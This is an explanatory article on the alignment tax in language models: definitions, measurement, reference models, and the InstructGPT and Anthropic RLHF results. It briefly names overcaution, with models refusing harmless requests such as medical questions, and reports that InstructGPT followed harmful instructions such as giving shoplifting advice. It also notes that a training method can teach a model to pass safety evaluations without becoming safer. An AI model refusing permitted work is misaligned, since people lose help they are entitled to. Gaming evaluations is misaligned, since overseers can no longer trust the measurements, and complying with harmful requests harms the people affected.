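# The alignment tax: its definitions, its variants and the claim that it can be negative

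## What an alignment tax is and how it is measured

An alignment tax, or safety tax, is the extra time and resources an aligned AI system requires, or the performance it loses, compared with a less aligned alternative. Aligning a system means getting it to try to do what the people responsible for it want. For a chat assistant, that includes following instructions, answering truthfully and declining to help with serious harm. This work takes staff, money and computing power, and it can make the system worse at other things. After safety training, a model may score lower on a mathematics test or refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. The work may also delay the model's release by months.

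According to the entry on the term at LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI alignment, the word "tax" is a little misleading because an alignment tax need not be money. It can also be developer time, extra compute (computing power) or decreased performance. The entry describes two extremes. Under "No Tax", aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. Under "Max Tax", aligning it destroys all performance, so people must choose between an unaligned AI and no benefit from AI at all.

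Reality presumably lies somewhere between the two, and the range is very wide. In a note on the Alignment Forum, Vivek Hebbar used "tax" for cases where an aligned system has a compute overhead of 1% to 100x. Where the overhead is 2 to 25 orders of magnitude, Hebbar wrote that alignment "isn't solved".

The idea of an alignment tax is older than the term. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that an aligned advanced AI needs extra code and testing, and that its builders cannot always do things the fastest way. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) He imagined a careful project and one that took every shortcut, both with the same ideas and similar computing resources, and claimed that the careful one would take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever is less.

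The alignment researcher Paul Christiano brought the term into use in a talk at the EA Global conference in August 2019. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* lists that talk as the first known use, notes that Christiano credited Yudkowsky with the idea, and quotes Christiano's definition, "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Yudkowsky had been writing about time, whereas Christiano meant the gap in competence between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and the most capable AI he could otherwise have. *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020), the published version of the talk, discusses two ways to reduce this gap: develop the kinds of algorithm that are easiest to align, or find ways to align the algorithms already in use without making them worse. Most measurements of the tax concern the second approach, because they start from existing large language models.

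### How developers align a language model

A large language model begins as a base model, a neural network that developers train on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. This stage, called pretraining, supplies most of the model's knowledge. A base model continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper, since both occur in its training text.

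Supervised fine-tuning makes the model answer requests. Developers collect prompts, have people write good responses to them, and train the network further on these examples. The objective is still to predict the next word, but each example is now a request followed by a helpful reply.

Writing good answers is slow work, and people find it easier to judge an answer than to produce one. Developers therefore have the model generate several answers to the same prompt and ask people which they prefer. On these comparisons they train a second network, the reward model, which gives every answer a number, r. In the usual formulation, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two numbers:

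P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen, and a response whose reward is higher by 2 has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model so that its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the fine-tuned model, because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model optimised hard enough against it will produce answers that score well without being good. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains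 the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Whether RLHF trains a model to be safe depends on how raters compare its answers. If they judge answers only on usefulness, the result is a helpful-only model, which follows instructions, even harmful ones. If they also mark down dangerous answers, the model gets some training in avoiding harm. An alignment tax measured for RLHF may therefore come from teaching the model to follow instructions, from making it safe, or from both.

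### Leike's three taxes

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's safety team when he wrote *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, divided the alignment tax into three kinds. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, compute and pay for the people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to get from a pretrained model to one aligned well enough to release. He put this at about nine months for GPT-3.

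The division matters because the taxes cause problems in different circumstances. Leike argued that where several companies sell similar models, even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers who care about a reduced capability will move to a competitor that has kept all of it. The same tax can be trivial when developers use AI systems to do alignment research. Suppose this research would cost 1% of the budget for a new model if there were no tax on the systems doing it. A 1,000% tax would make the research eleven times as expensive, or 11% of the budget. That is a lot of money, but it would not drive customers away. Delay still matters here, since alignment research that falls behind the growth of AI capabilities is of little use.

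Leike groups alignment taxes the way a developer would account for them. For interpreting experiments, it is more convenient to group them by what can be measured: performance, compute, development time and usability.

| Leike's category | What it contains | Cost measured |
|---|---|---|
| Performance tax | Lower scores on tests of ability | Performance |
| Performance tax | Legitimate requests refused, or answered less usefully | Usability |
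| Performance tax, restated as extra computing | More computation at each use to recover the lost score | Compute |
| Development tax | Computation spent on alignment training | Compute |
| Development tax | Work by researchers, engineers and paid raters | Development time |
| Time-to-deployment tax | Calendar time before release | Development time |

Usability should be considered separately because standard tests largely miss it. Leike's example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with conservative safeguards that made some legitimate uses harder. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and were more widely adopted, though he noted that the products also differed in other ways. A benchmark of picture quality would have shown no tax on DALL·E 2, because the safeguards did not worsen the pictures it did make.

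Development time is also awkward to measure, because it has no standard unit. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts both implementation complexity and any loss of general capability as part of a technique's safety tax. It argues that developers are more likely to adopt a technique that fits into their existing training process. The technique it proposes adds synthetic documents to the training data and needs no new algorithm. The technique is therefore simple to implement, but this is a judgement that cannot be subtracted from a test score.

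### From test scores to computing

Performance is the cost that researchers measure most often, and the usual measure is a subtraction:

tax = score of the reference model − score of the aligned model

If the reference model gets 70% of a test right and the aligned model gets 67%, the tax is 3 points. If the aligned model gets 73%, the tax is −3 points. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax as Δ_tax = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe), where θ_pre and θ_safe are the model's parameters before and after safety training and Φ is its score on a collection of general tests. The tax therefore depends heavily on which tests are included. An average tax of zero can also hide a five-point gain in following instructions and a five-point loss in translation, which still matters to a customer who wants translations.

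Points are also hard to compare with money. A three-point fall may be minor or serious, depending on the test. Leike therefore proposed converting the loss into inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer rather than the computation used to train it. If the aligned model needs T% more inference compute to match the reference model's score, the tax is T%.

Best-of-n sampling is one simple way to use more compute. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, and a reward model or some other checker picks the best. A model that needs best-of-2 on every task uses twice the compute, so its tax is 100%. Leike's other example was a model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks. He multiplied 4 by 10% and got 40%, but a reader on LessWrong noticed a mistake. Leike's figure counts all four runs as extra, although one of them would have happened anyway. The remaining 90% of tasks still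 take one run each, so the total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the original compute, and the tax is 30%.

When a share f of tasks needs n times the compute, the tax is f × (n − 1), which stays small even for a large n if f is small enough. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses this arithmetic to argue that a company could stay competitive by reserving compute-hungry safety measures for the fewer than 1% of tasks that could lead to catastrophe. Using twenty times the usual compute on 1% of tasks adds only 19% to the total. This greatly weakens the usual objection that a rival without such measures will undercut any company that pays for them, because the objection assumes that the company applies them to every action. The argument does require someone to identify the dangerous tasks beforehand, at low cost.

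Converting points into compute is harder than these examples suggest. Even in the most favourable case, where every attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p and the checker always recognises a correct answer, the same tax can correspond to different losses in points. Best-of-n then succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, so an aligned model with p = 0.5 gets to 75% with two attempts, and one with p = 0.2 gets to 36%. The second attempt doubles the compute, so a fall from 75% to 50% and a fall from 36% to 20% are both a 100% tax, although the first is a loss of 25 points and the second of 16.

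In practice, the checker also uses computation, and many tasks have no good checker. If the aligned model never succeeds at a task, no number of attempts will restore the score, so the tax for that task is infinite. This is often true of refusals, because a model that reliably declines a harmless medical question will also decline it on the tenth attempt. The conversion therefore works much better for lost accuracy than for lost usability.

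In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) mentions a different measure, the amount of training compute equivalent to the drop in capability. The tax is then how much smaller the training run could have been and still produced a model as capable as the aligned one.

### Which model to compare with

The subtraction is only as informative as its first term. People who measure alignment taxes have not agreed on what that term should be, and there are at least three reasonable candidates.

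The base model is the easiest baseline to obtain, since every aligned model is fine-tuned from one. Comparing the two shows how fine-tuning as a whole changed a set of abilities. But most of that fine-tuning taught the model to follow instructions, and a developer with no interest in safety would have done that anyway. If an aligned assistant beats its base model, the instruction training may account for the entire improvement.

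A helpful-only model made with equal effort isolates the effect of safety training better. The developer starts from the same base model, uses the same amount of computation and the same number of human comparisons, and leaves out only the training to avoid harm. But if the safety data was added to the helpfulness data, the aligned model had more training, so the effort isn't equal. If the safety data replaced some of the helpfulness data, part of the measured tax comes from having less helpfulness data.

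The third candidate for comparison is whatever else the developer could have done with the same money, such as a longer pretraining run, a bigger model, or fine-tuning for the skills customers pay for. Economists would call this the opportunity cost, and it is the comparison a company ought to make when deciding on its budget. It is also the hardest to make, because someone has to build the alternative or at least estimate how good it would have been.

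The choice can settle the sign of the answer. Suppose that an aligned model scores 58 on some test, and that the three references score as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Reference model | Its score | Tax on the aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50 | −8 |
| Helpful-only model, equal effort | 62 | +4 |
| Best other use of the same money | 66 | +8 |

One developer could truthfully say that alignment raised a model's score on a test by eight points, another that safety training lowered that same score by four, and a third that the company gave up eight points on it.

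Published definitions are often vague about the reference model, and practice does not always follow them. LessWrong's definition refers only to "an unaligned alternative". Leike used the base model as his reference for OpenAI's InstructGPT, but compared DALL·E 2 with the same product without its safeguards. Sun and colleagues' formula uses a freshly pretrained model as the reference, but their experiments start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which Alibaba and Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The experiments therefore measure the effect of further safety training on a finished assistant. This is a sensible thing to measure, but it is neither the tax in their formula nor the tax of making a model safe from scratch. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which deals with models trained to reason at length before answering, is more consistent and uses the reasoning model just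 before safety training as its reference.

### Holding safety constant

A method that does nothing has no alignment tax, so comparing methods by their tax alone can easily favor a weak one by accident. Suppose one method of safety training lowers a model's score on a general test by one point and leaves it complying with 30% of harmful requests, while another lowers the score by four points and leaves it complying with 2%. The first has the lower tax, but perhaps only because it is the weaker treatment. To find out, one would have to strengthen it until compliance also fell to 2% and then look at the test score again.

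Canale builds this requirement into the definition. A model's alignment burden is the amount of a resource that a method needs to bring the model from a starting point to a safety target, with the resource, method and starting point all specified. The target is a maximum rate of violations on a given evaluation. The resource can be compute, training data or capability, and when it is capability, the burden is the alignment tax "measured at a fixed safety level". In one analysis, the target was to bring the success rate of adversarial attacks on a set of text classifiers below 10%. The compute needed grew as N^0.60, where N is the size of the model (the 95% interval for the exponent is 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. Without the common 10% target, the exponent would have no clear meaning. Canale does not extend the result to today's assistants, which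 would be rash because the classifiers are small and the analysis covers only one risk.

A fixed target has a weakness too, because it holds constant only what the evaluation detects. Two models can both comply with 2% of the harmful requests on a list and still behave quite differently on requests that nobody thought to include. Canale therefore distinguishes observed alignment, which is measured by the evaluation in use, from true alignment, which would account for every failure, including those that no audit has found. If one method teaches a model to pass the evaluation and another makes it safer in general, the first may have a lower tax because it does less.

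The tax also depends heavily on how much safety is required. In *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt treats the tax as the ratio of spending on safety to spending on capability and lets it vary as a technology becomes more powerful. Some problems, like errors in a noisy signal, have a solution that costs almost nothing to apply once someone has found it, so the ratio then falls. Others, like computer security, need new spending for as long as the technology keeps developing. Because safety is a matter of degree, he draws a family of curves, one for each level of risk that society might tolerate. The curves lie close together when people understand a danger well. When they don't, as may be the case with AI, the curves spread out, and two people who disagree only about the acceptable risk could arrive at very different taxes.

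### Negative taxes and the trade-off frontier

An alignment tax is negative when the aligned system performs better than the reference or needs fewer resources. Leike allows for this, and says that for most purposes the usability tax of assistants relative to base models has been strongly negative. Defining the tax as a difference in scores also allows for it, but some definitions don't. *SAVeR²* uses the same difference but sets the minimum at zero, so there is no tax if reasoning performance holds steady or rises, and any gain goes unmeasured. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and defines the safety tax as the phenomenon that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance", which settles an empirical question by definition. Whether the actual tax can fall below zero is disputed. *The case for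 a negative alignment tax*, by the company AE Studio, challenges the view that "No Tax" is the best one can hope for.

A negative tax on one test is a weaker result than a Pareto improvement, the economists' term for a change that makes at least one thing better and nothing worse. A model that gains five points in following instructions and loses two in translation has a negative tax on average, but the change is not a Pareto improvement. In practice, the term can cover only what somebody measured. If a model becomes safer and better at mathematics but less interesting to talk to, the result will look like a Pareto improvement unless somebody tested for that loss.

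A related idea, the trade-off frontier or Pareto frontier, applies to a whole set of possible models, plotted with safety on one axis and capability on the other. A model is dominated if another is at least as good on both axes and better on one. The models that are not dominated form the frontier, along which more of one quality always means less of the other. *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for AI systems that improve themselves, describes this trade-off between capability and alignment, with different stopping rules and constraint strengths producing different points.

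The frontier's position depends on the training method. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with DPO on a Qwen model, using six checkpoints from each training run, and finds that the two methods trace separate frontiers. That paper uses a variant of the tax that measures how far a model's other values shift when training targets one of them, in this case a desire for power, rather than how much capability the model loses. A better method can move the frontier outward. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) reports this for a technique that limits safety training to the parts of the network where it interferes least with general ability. In each model tested, the technique achieved a better combination of safety and utility than two standard approaches.

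The trade-off between safety and capability can remain after such a result. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an old method can produce either a model with safety 70 and capability 60 or one with safety 90 and capability 50. A new method can produce safety 70 with capability 72, or safety 90 with capability 63. The safer new model beats the less safe old one on both counts. That is a real Pareto improvement, and with the old model as the reference the tax is −3 points. But a developer who has the new method can also use it to build the model with safety 70 and capability 72. Measured against that model, the tax on the extra twenty points of safety is nine points of capability, compared with ten under the old method. A company that cares only about capability therefore has nearly as much reason as before to forgo the extra safety.

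## InstructGPT: lower benchmark scores, more satisfied users

OpenAI made the assistant InstructGPT from GPT-3, its 2020 base model. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, but people who read its answers judged them much better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reported both results and called the lower test scores an "alignment tax".

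### The three training steps

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each starting from a GPT-3 model of the same size. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgements. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT.

The first step was supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts. Contractors wrote the answers, and they also wrote most of the prompts, because customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions.

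To produce training data for the reward model, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons instead of one. All three sizes of InstructGPT used the same reward model, which had 6 billion parameters.

The reinforcement learning used another 31,000 customer prompts, with no human answers or ratings. The model wrote 256,000 answers, about eight per prompt, and the reward model scored them. The algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much a single update can change the model.

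Contractors producing the training data put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. InstructGPT is therefore close to a helpful-only model, although OpenAI reversed these priorities for the final evaluations.

### Lower scores

Ouyang and colleagues found that scores fell on four tests in particular. SQuAD consists of questions about a paragraph, some of which the paragraph doesn't answer. DROP's questions require some reasoning about the facts in a passage, such as working out which age group in a city is the second largest. In HellaSwag, the model has to choose the most sensible continuation of a short description. The fourth test is translation from French to English. The researchers ran each test both "zero-shot", with only the question in the prompt, and "few-shot", with several worked examples before it.

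These scores are for the 175-billion-parameter models. The HellaSwag score is the percentage of correct answers, and the others measure how closely the model's words match a reference answer.

| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, zero-shot | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD, few-shot | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
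| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag, zero-shot | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English, zero-shot | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

RLHF by itself lowered scores by 21 points on zero-shot SQuAD and 15 on zero-shot translation, but by only 4 on HellaSwag. Some scores went up. On RTE, a test of whether one statement follows from another, the zero-shot score rose from 56% to 70%.

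### Mixing pretraining data back in

Researchers call this kind of loss catastrophic forgetting: training on new examples overwrites some of what a network learned from earlier ones. The remedy in InstructGPT was to keep training on the earlier ones too. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI adjusted the model to maximise

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π_RL(z) ]

The first E is an average over customer prompts x and the model's answers y, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for y.

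The term with β penalizes the model for drifting. π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability it had after supervised fine-tuning alone. OpenAI set β to 0.02, so an answer that has become 100 times more likely loses 0.02 × log 100, or about 0.09, from its reward. When two answers' rewards differ by 0.09, the reward model predicts that a person would prefer the better one about 52% of the time. The penalty is mild enough that the model can change a lot for a modest improvement in reward.

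In the last term, which is the addition, z is a passage drawn at random from the text on which OpenAI had trained GPT-3, and log π_RL(z) is higher the better the model predicts that passage. The coefficient γ, which OpenAI set to 27.8, determines the term's weight. Ouyang and colleagues call the version with the extra term PPO-ptx and the version without it (γ = 0) PPO. The name InstructGPT refers to PPO-ptx.

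*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* treats such a term as a regularizer, an addition to the objective that limits how much the model loses in order to fit the new data.

According to that 2025 paper, a model trained only on the new data drifts away from its base model and forgets part of what it learned in pretraining.

The extra term recovered most of the losses. PPO-ptx beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag and matched it on few-shot SQuAD, but it remained 3 to 5 points behind in translation and about 4 points behind on zero-shot SQuAD. On zero-shot DROP, the extra term recovered only 2 of the 14 points lost.

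The DROP result may have more to do with format than with ability. A GPT-3 fine-tuned with only the supervised step scored 15.8 zero-shot, far below the original, but 35.9 few-shot, slightly above it. DROP compares each answer with a reference of a few words, so a correct answer in a full sentence gets a low score. The worked examples in a few-shot prompt show the model that short answers are wanted, which would explain why it catches up with the original. If so, part of this tax is a change in answer style that a better prompt can reverse.

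Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, which was to strengthen the objective's existing penalty on drift. They tested it on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, without pretraining data and with the original GPT-3 as the point of comparison. Even when they raised β to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, SQuAD and DROP scores didn't fully recover, and the reward fell sharply.

This is probably because the penalty acts only on answers to customers' prompts. It limits the changes that raters want and does little to protect abilities that those prompts seldom use. The pretraining term covers a much wider range of text and leaves the model freer to change how it answers customers. On the same small model, γ values of 20 or more reversed the losses, with a smaller fall in reward.

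This remedy recovered part of the lost performance but required more compute. OpenAI used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model wrote, which doubled the training time. With four, the model often got worse at predicting pretraining text as training went on. With 32, early human ratings looked better, but training took several times as long.

PPO-ptx may also have given up some truthfulness. TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. When the prompt told models to reply that they had no comment unless they were certain, the largest PPO model avoided falsehoods 94% of the time, PPO-ptx 61% and GPT-3 44%. With an ordinary question prompt, the gap between PPO and PPO-ptx was much smaller, at 76% against 71%. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic grader behind these figures overstated the gains of the PPO models, so the true gap may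 be narrower. But they also warn that training on pretraining data can bring back undesirable behaviour present in that data. PPO-ptx has a lower performance tax than PPO, but the two models are not equally aligned.

### The compute cost

OpenAI measured training compute in petaflop/s-days. One is the work of a computer that performs 10^15 operations a second for a whole day.

| Training run, 175 billion parameters | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's compute |
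|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 pretraining | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| PPO-ptx | 60 | 1.6% |

Together, the two fine-tuning runs used 64.9 petaflop/s-days, or 1.8% of the compute used to train GPT-3. When it answers, InstructGPT also uses no more compute per word than GPT-3, because the networks are the same size.

The 1.8% leaves out the reward model, the experimental runs, the contractors' pay and months of staff work. Ouyang and colleagues say data collection and all the training runs, experiments included, cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did, but don't say what fraction. Leike, who co-led the project, later guessed that the total development cost was 5–20% of GPT-3's.

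Even the higher figure, 65 petaflop/s-days, would have extended GPT-3's pretraining by less than 2%, which would hardly have changed the model. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' prompts, investing in alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models.

### What the raters preferred

On prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had not used in training, contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points). Part of that advantage came from GPT-3's need for careful prompting. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for an introductory text, with examples, that would make GPT-3 follow instructions. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the same GPT-3 model with the better text 71% of the time (±4 points).

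Raters also preferred the smallest InstructGPT's answers to those of the largest GPT-3, even though the smaller model has less than a hundredth of the parameters and even when GPT-3 had the introductory text. Compute per word is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a customer with typical requests could get better answers with about 1% of the compute. By Leike's conversion of performance into inference compute, this is a tax of about −99%.

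The small model was clearly worse than the largest GPT-3 at other tasks. It scored 56% on few-shot HellaSwag, against 79% for GPT-3, and 27.7 on translation, against 39.9.

Benchmark scores and raters' judgments differed partly because they were based on different tasks. Writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of customers' prompts, while classification and question answering, the main tasks in public benchmarks, made up about 18%. To see whether training on benchmark-style tasks would satisfy customers, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of them, FLAN and T0. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

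There are two reasons to discount the preference results a little. The raters were paid contractors who had to guess what each customer wanted, and customers had written most of the test prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The researchers checked for both problems as far as they could. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. Raters also preferred it on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, though PPO-ptx did slightly worse there at the larger sizes.

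Leike later concluded, largely from this comparison, that usability taxes had been strongly negative relative to base models. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, he added that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size, and probably would even if the base models used much more compute per answer. He also noted that the preference figures don't account for content restrictions.

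### How much safety the training bought

InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising a given text, where the answer should add no new information, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

The toxicity results are more revealing. Ouyang and colleagues gave the models the beginnings of 5,000 sentences, many of them offensive, and had them write the rest. Perspective, an automatic tool for rating text, then scored the completions for toxicity. The researchers repeated the test with an instruction to be polite and respectful, and again with an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. The largest models had these average scores, where lower is less toxic:

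| Instruction | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, InstructGPT and GPT-3 were equally toxic. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when told to be respectful and considerably more toxic when told to be offensive. Human raters, who judged a smaller set without the offensive instruction, also found InstructGPT better only when the models were told to be respectful. GPT-3's score hardly changed with the instruction, but InstructGPT's was twice as high with the offensive instruction as with the respectful one. The training had mainly made it easier for users to raise or lower the model's toxicity.

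The same thing happened with harmful questions. When the researchers asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 continued with a list of similar questions, including how to get away with murder. InstructGPT gave advice on shoplifting. The researchers picked the prompt to illustrate this behaviour, but they also say that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that, in most cases, the models follow an instruction even if the result could be harmful.

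The negative usability tax therefore comes mostly from teaching a model to follow instructions. InstructGPT gives little information about the drawbacks of training a model to decline harmful requests, since OpenAI left that for later work. Ouyang and colleagues did foresee one drawback, that such a model might also refuse innocuous instructions.

### Pretraining data in later models

Some developers still use a version of the InstructGPT remedy. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), about a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes using a "PTX loss" during reinforcement learning, but computing it on hand-selected, high-quality examples. The training data for Jupiter-N, a model built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, includes some of Nemotron's own fine-tuning data and text that the unmodified Nemotron generated, according to *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026). Developers without access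 to the original data can use generated text instead, which *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports prevents forgetting just as well.

It is unclear how common the practice is. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls replay, the usual name for mixing in earlier data, the most widely adopted defence against forgetting. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, say that developers rarely use it in supervised fine-tuning because they don't expect it to help with the new task. Both can be true if many developers use no defence, or use another one, such as averaging the weights of the model before and after alignment.

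Kotha and Liang found that replay can also help with the new task. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to navigate websites, adding general instruction data improved its accuracy by up to 4.5%. Replay again requires more compute, since training takes twice as many steps if half of them use old data.

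## Anthropic's first assistants: losses in small models, gains in large ones

OpenAI had to mix pretraining data back into InstructGPT's training to limit the model's losses on standard tests. Anthropic, a company that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, reported that its largest models didn't need this remedy. In two papers, from December 2021 and April 2022, its researchers aligned language models of seven sizes and compared them with unaligned versions. The small models mostly got worse at standard tests, while the two largest mostly stayed about the same or improved. The second paper called the improvements "alignment bonuses", and people have since cited them to argue more generally that alignment can bring gains that offset its drawbacks.

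The models had 13 million, 42 million, 197 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. Anthropic trained each of them on 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so size was almost the only difference between them.

### A long prompt

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, defined an aligned assistant as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. They began with one of the easiest methods, prompting. Two of them wrote a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. The prompt comes before the user's request. Because a language model tends to continue a text in the way it began, it answers much as the assistant in those conversations would.

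A long prompt has a compute cost, since the model has to process it at every use. It also takes up much of the context window, the 8,192 tokens these models could take into account at once. Askell and colleagues therefore tried to train the prompt's effect into the model, which they called context distillation. The training minimises

D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of predictions is from another. The model in training learns to make the same predictions without the prompt that the original model makes with it.

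Distilling a prompt into a model differs from fine-tuning the model on the prompt. If the prompt is a list of the numbers from 1 to 63, a model with the list in its context predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list learns that such lists occur, but doesn't predict that its next text will start at 64. Distillation preserves the first behaviour, apparently with a small loss. Contractors who chatted with both the prompted and the distilled model preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time.

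We can measure how much a prompt lowers performance by comparing the same model with and without it. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt and the distillation both lowered accuracy slightly, by about as much in large models as in small ones. Changing the test's layout affected the scores much more than the prompt did, so this small tax may not mean much.

The results were different on two programming tests, HumanEval and QuixBugs, where the prompt made the small models significantly worse and the 13B and 52B models noticeably better. Askell and colleagues ran these tests on versions of the models fine-tuned on Python code. HumanEval provides the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest, which a computer then runs. QuixBugs, originally a set of faulty programs to repair, became a test of the same kind.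 The researchers attribute the small models' losses to confusion caused by the prompt, since small models are poor at using a long context.

The prompt's effect on alignment also depended on model size. Without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text than smaller ones. With it, toxicity tended to fall as models grew, even though none of the 14 conversations in the prompt shows the assistant refusing anything. But a prompt is a mild intervention, and Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive ones might still carry an alignment tax.

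### The alignment bonus

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried a more intensive method. Crowdworkers talked with Anthropic's models and chose between two possible replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In others they tried to provoke harmful behavior, such as planning a bank robbery, and chose the *more* harmful reply, which the training treated as the worse one. Most of the paper's results use about 96,000 comparisons of the first kind and 44,000 of the second.

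Anthropic trained reward models, which it calls preference models, on these comparisons and then ran reinforcement learning with PPO, the algorithm OpenAI had used. The procedure was simpler than InstructGPT's because it started from the context-distilled models, with no supervised training on human-written answers and no pretraining data. The penalty on drift was also very weak, with a coefficient of 0.001, a twentieth of OpenAI's, and Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary.

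They then averaged accuracy over seven tests: Lambada, HellaSwag, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), OpenBookQA, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (all three school science questions), and TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions). In the zero-shot setting, RLHF lowered the average of the small models and raised that of the 13B and 52B models. With few-shot prompts, the two largest models did about as well as before RLHF.

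The largest models improved on every zero-shot test except TriviaQA. Unlike the science questions, TriviaQA isn't multiple choice. The model writes its own answer, and a grader compares it with a reference. An assistant that has learned to answer in sentences could lose points that way, as InstructGPT may have done on DROP, though it could also have become worse at recalling facts.

Bai and colleagues estimated that the tax disappears at about 10 billion parameters. They had no model between 2.7 and 13 billion, so the change could have come anywhere in that range. They expected forgetting to explain at least part of the change, because earlier research had found that larger networks forget less when they learn something new.

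Size can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than three times as many as Anthropic's largest model, but RLHF without pretraining data lowered its zero-shot HellaSwag score by about 4 points, while Anthropic's 52B model gained on the same test. OpenAI and Anthropic used different training data, procedures and ways of presenting the questions, any of which could account for the difference.

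### What the gains consisted of

Bai and colleagues mention several reasons for caution. The small models were harder to train stably, and crowdworkers had given nearly all their feedback on answers from 52B models. A preference model trained on those comparisons is less reliable when it scores a small model's clumsier answers, so some of the small models' alignment tax may come from using feedback on a much larger model's answers. That part of the tax would be specific to this experiment, and a developer could avoid it by collecting comparisons of the small model's own answers.

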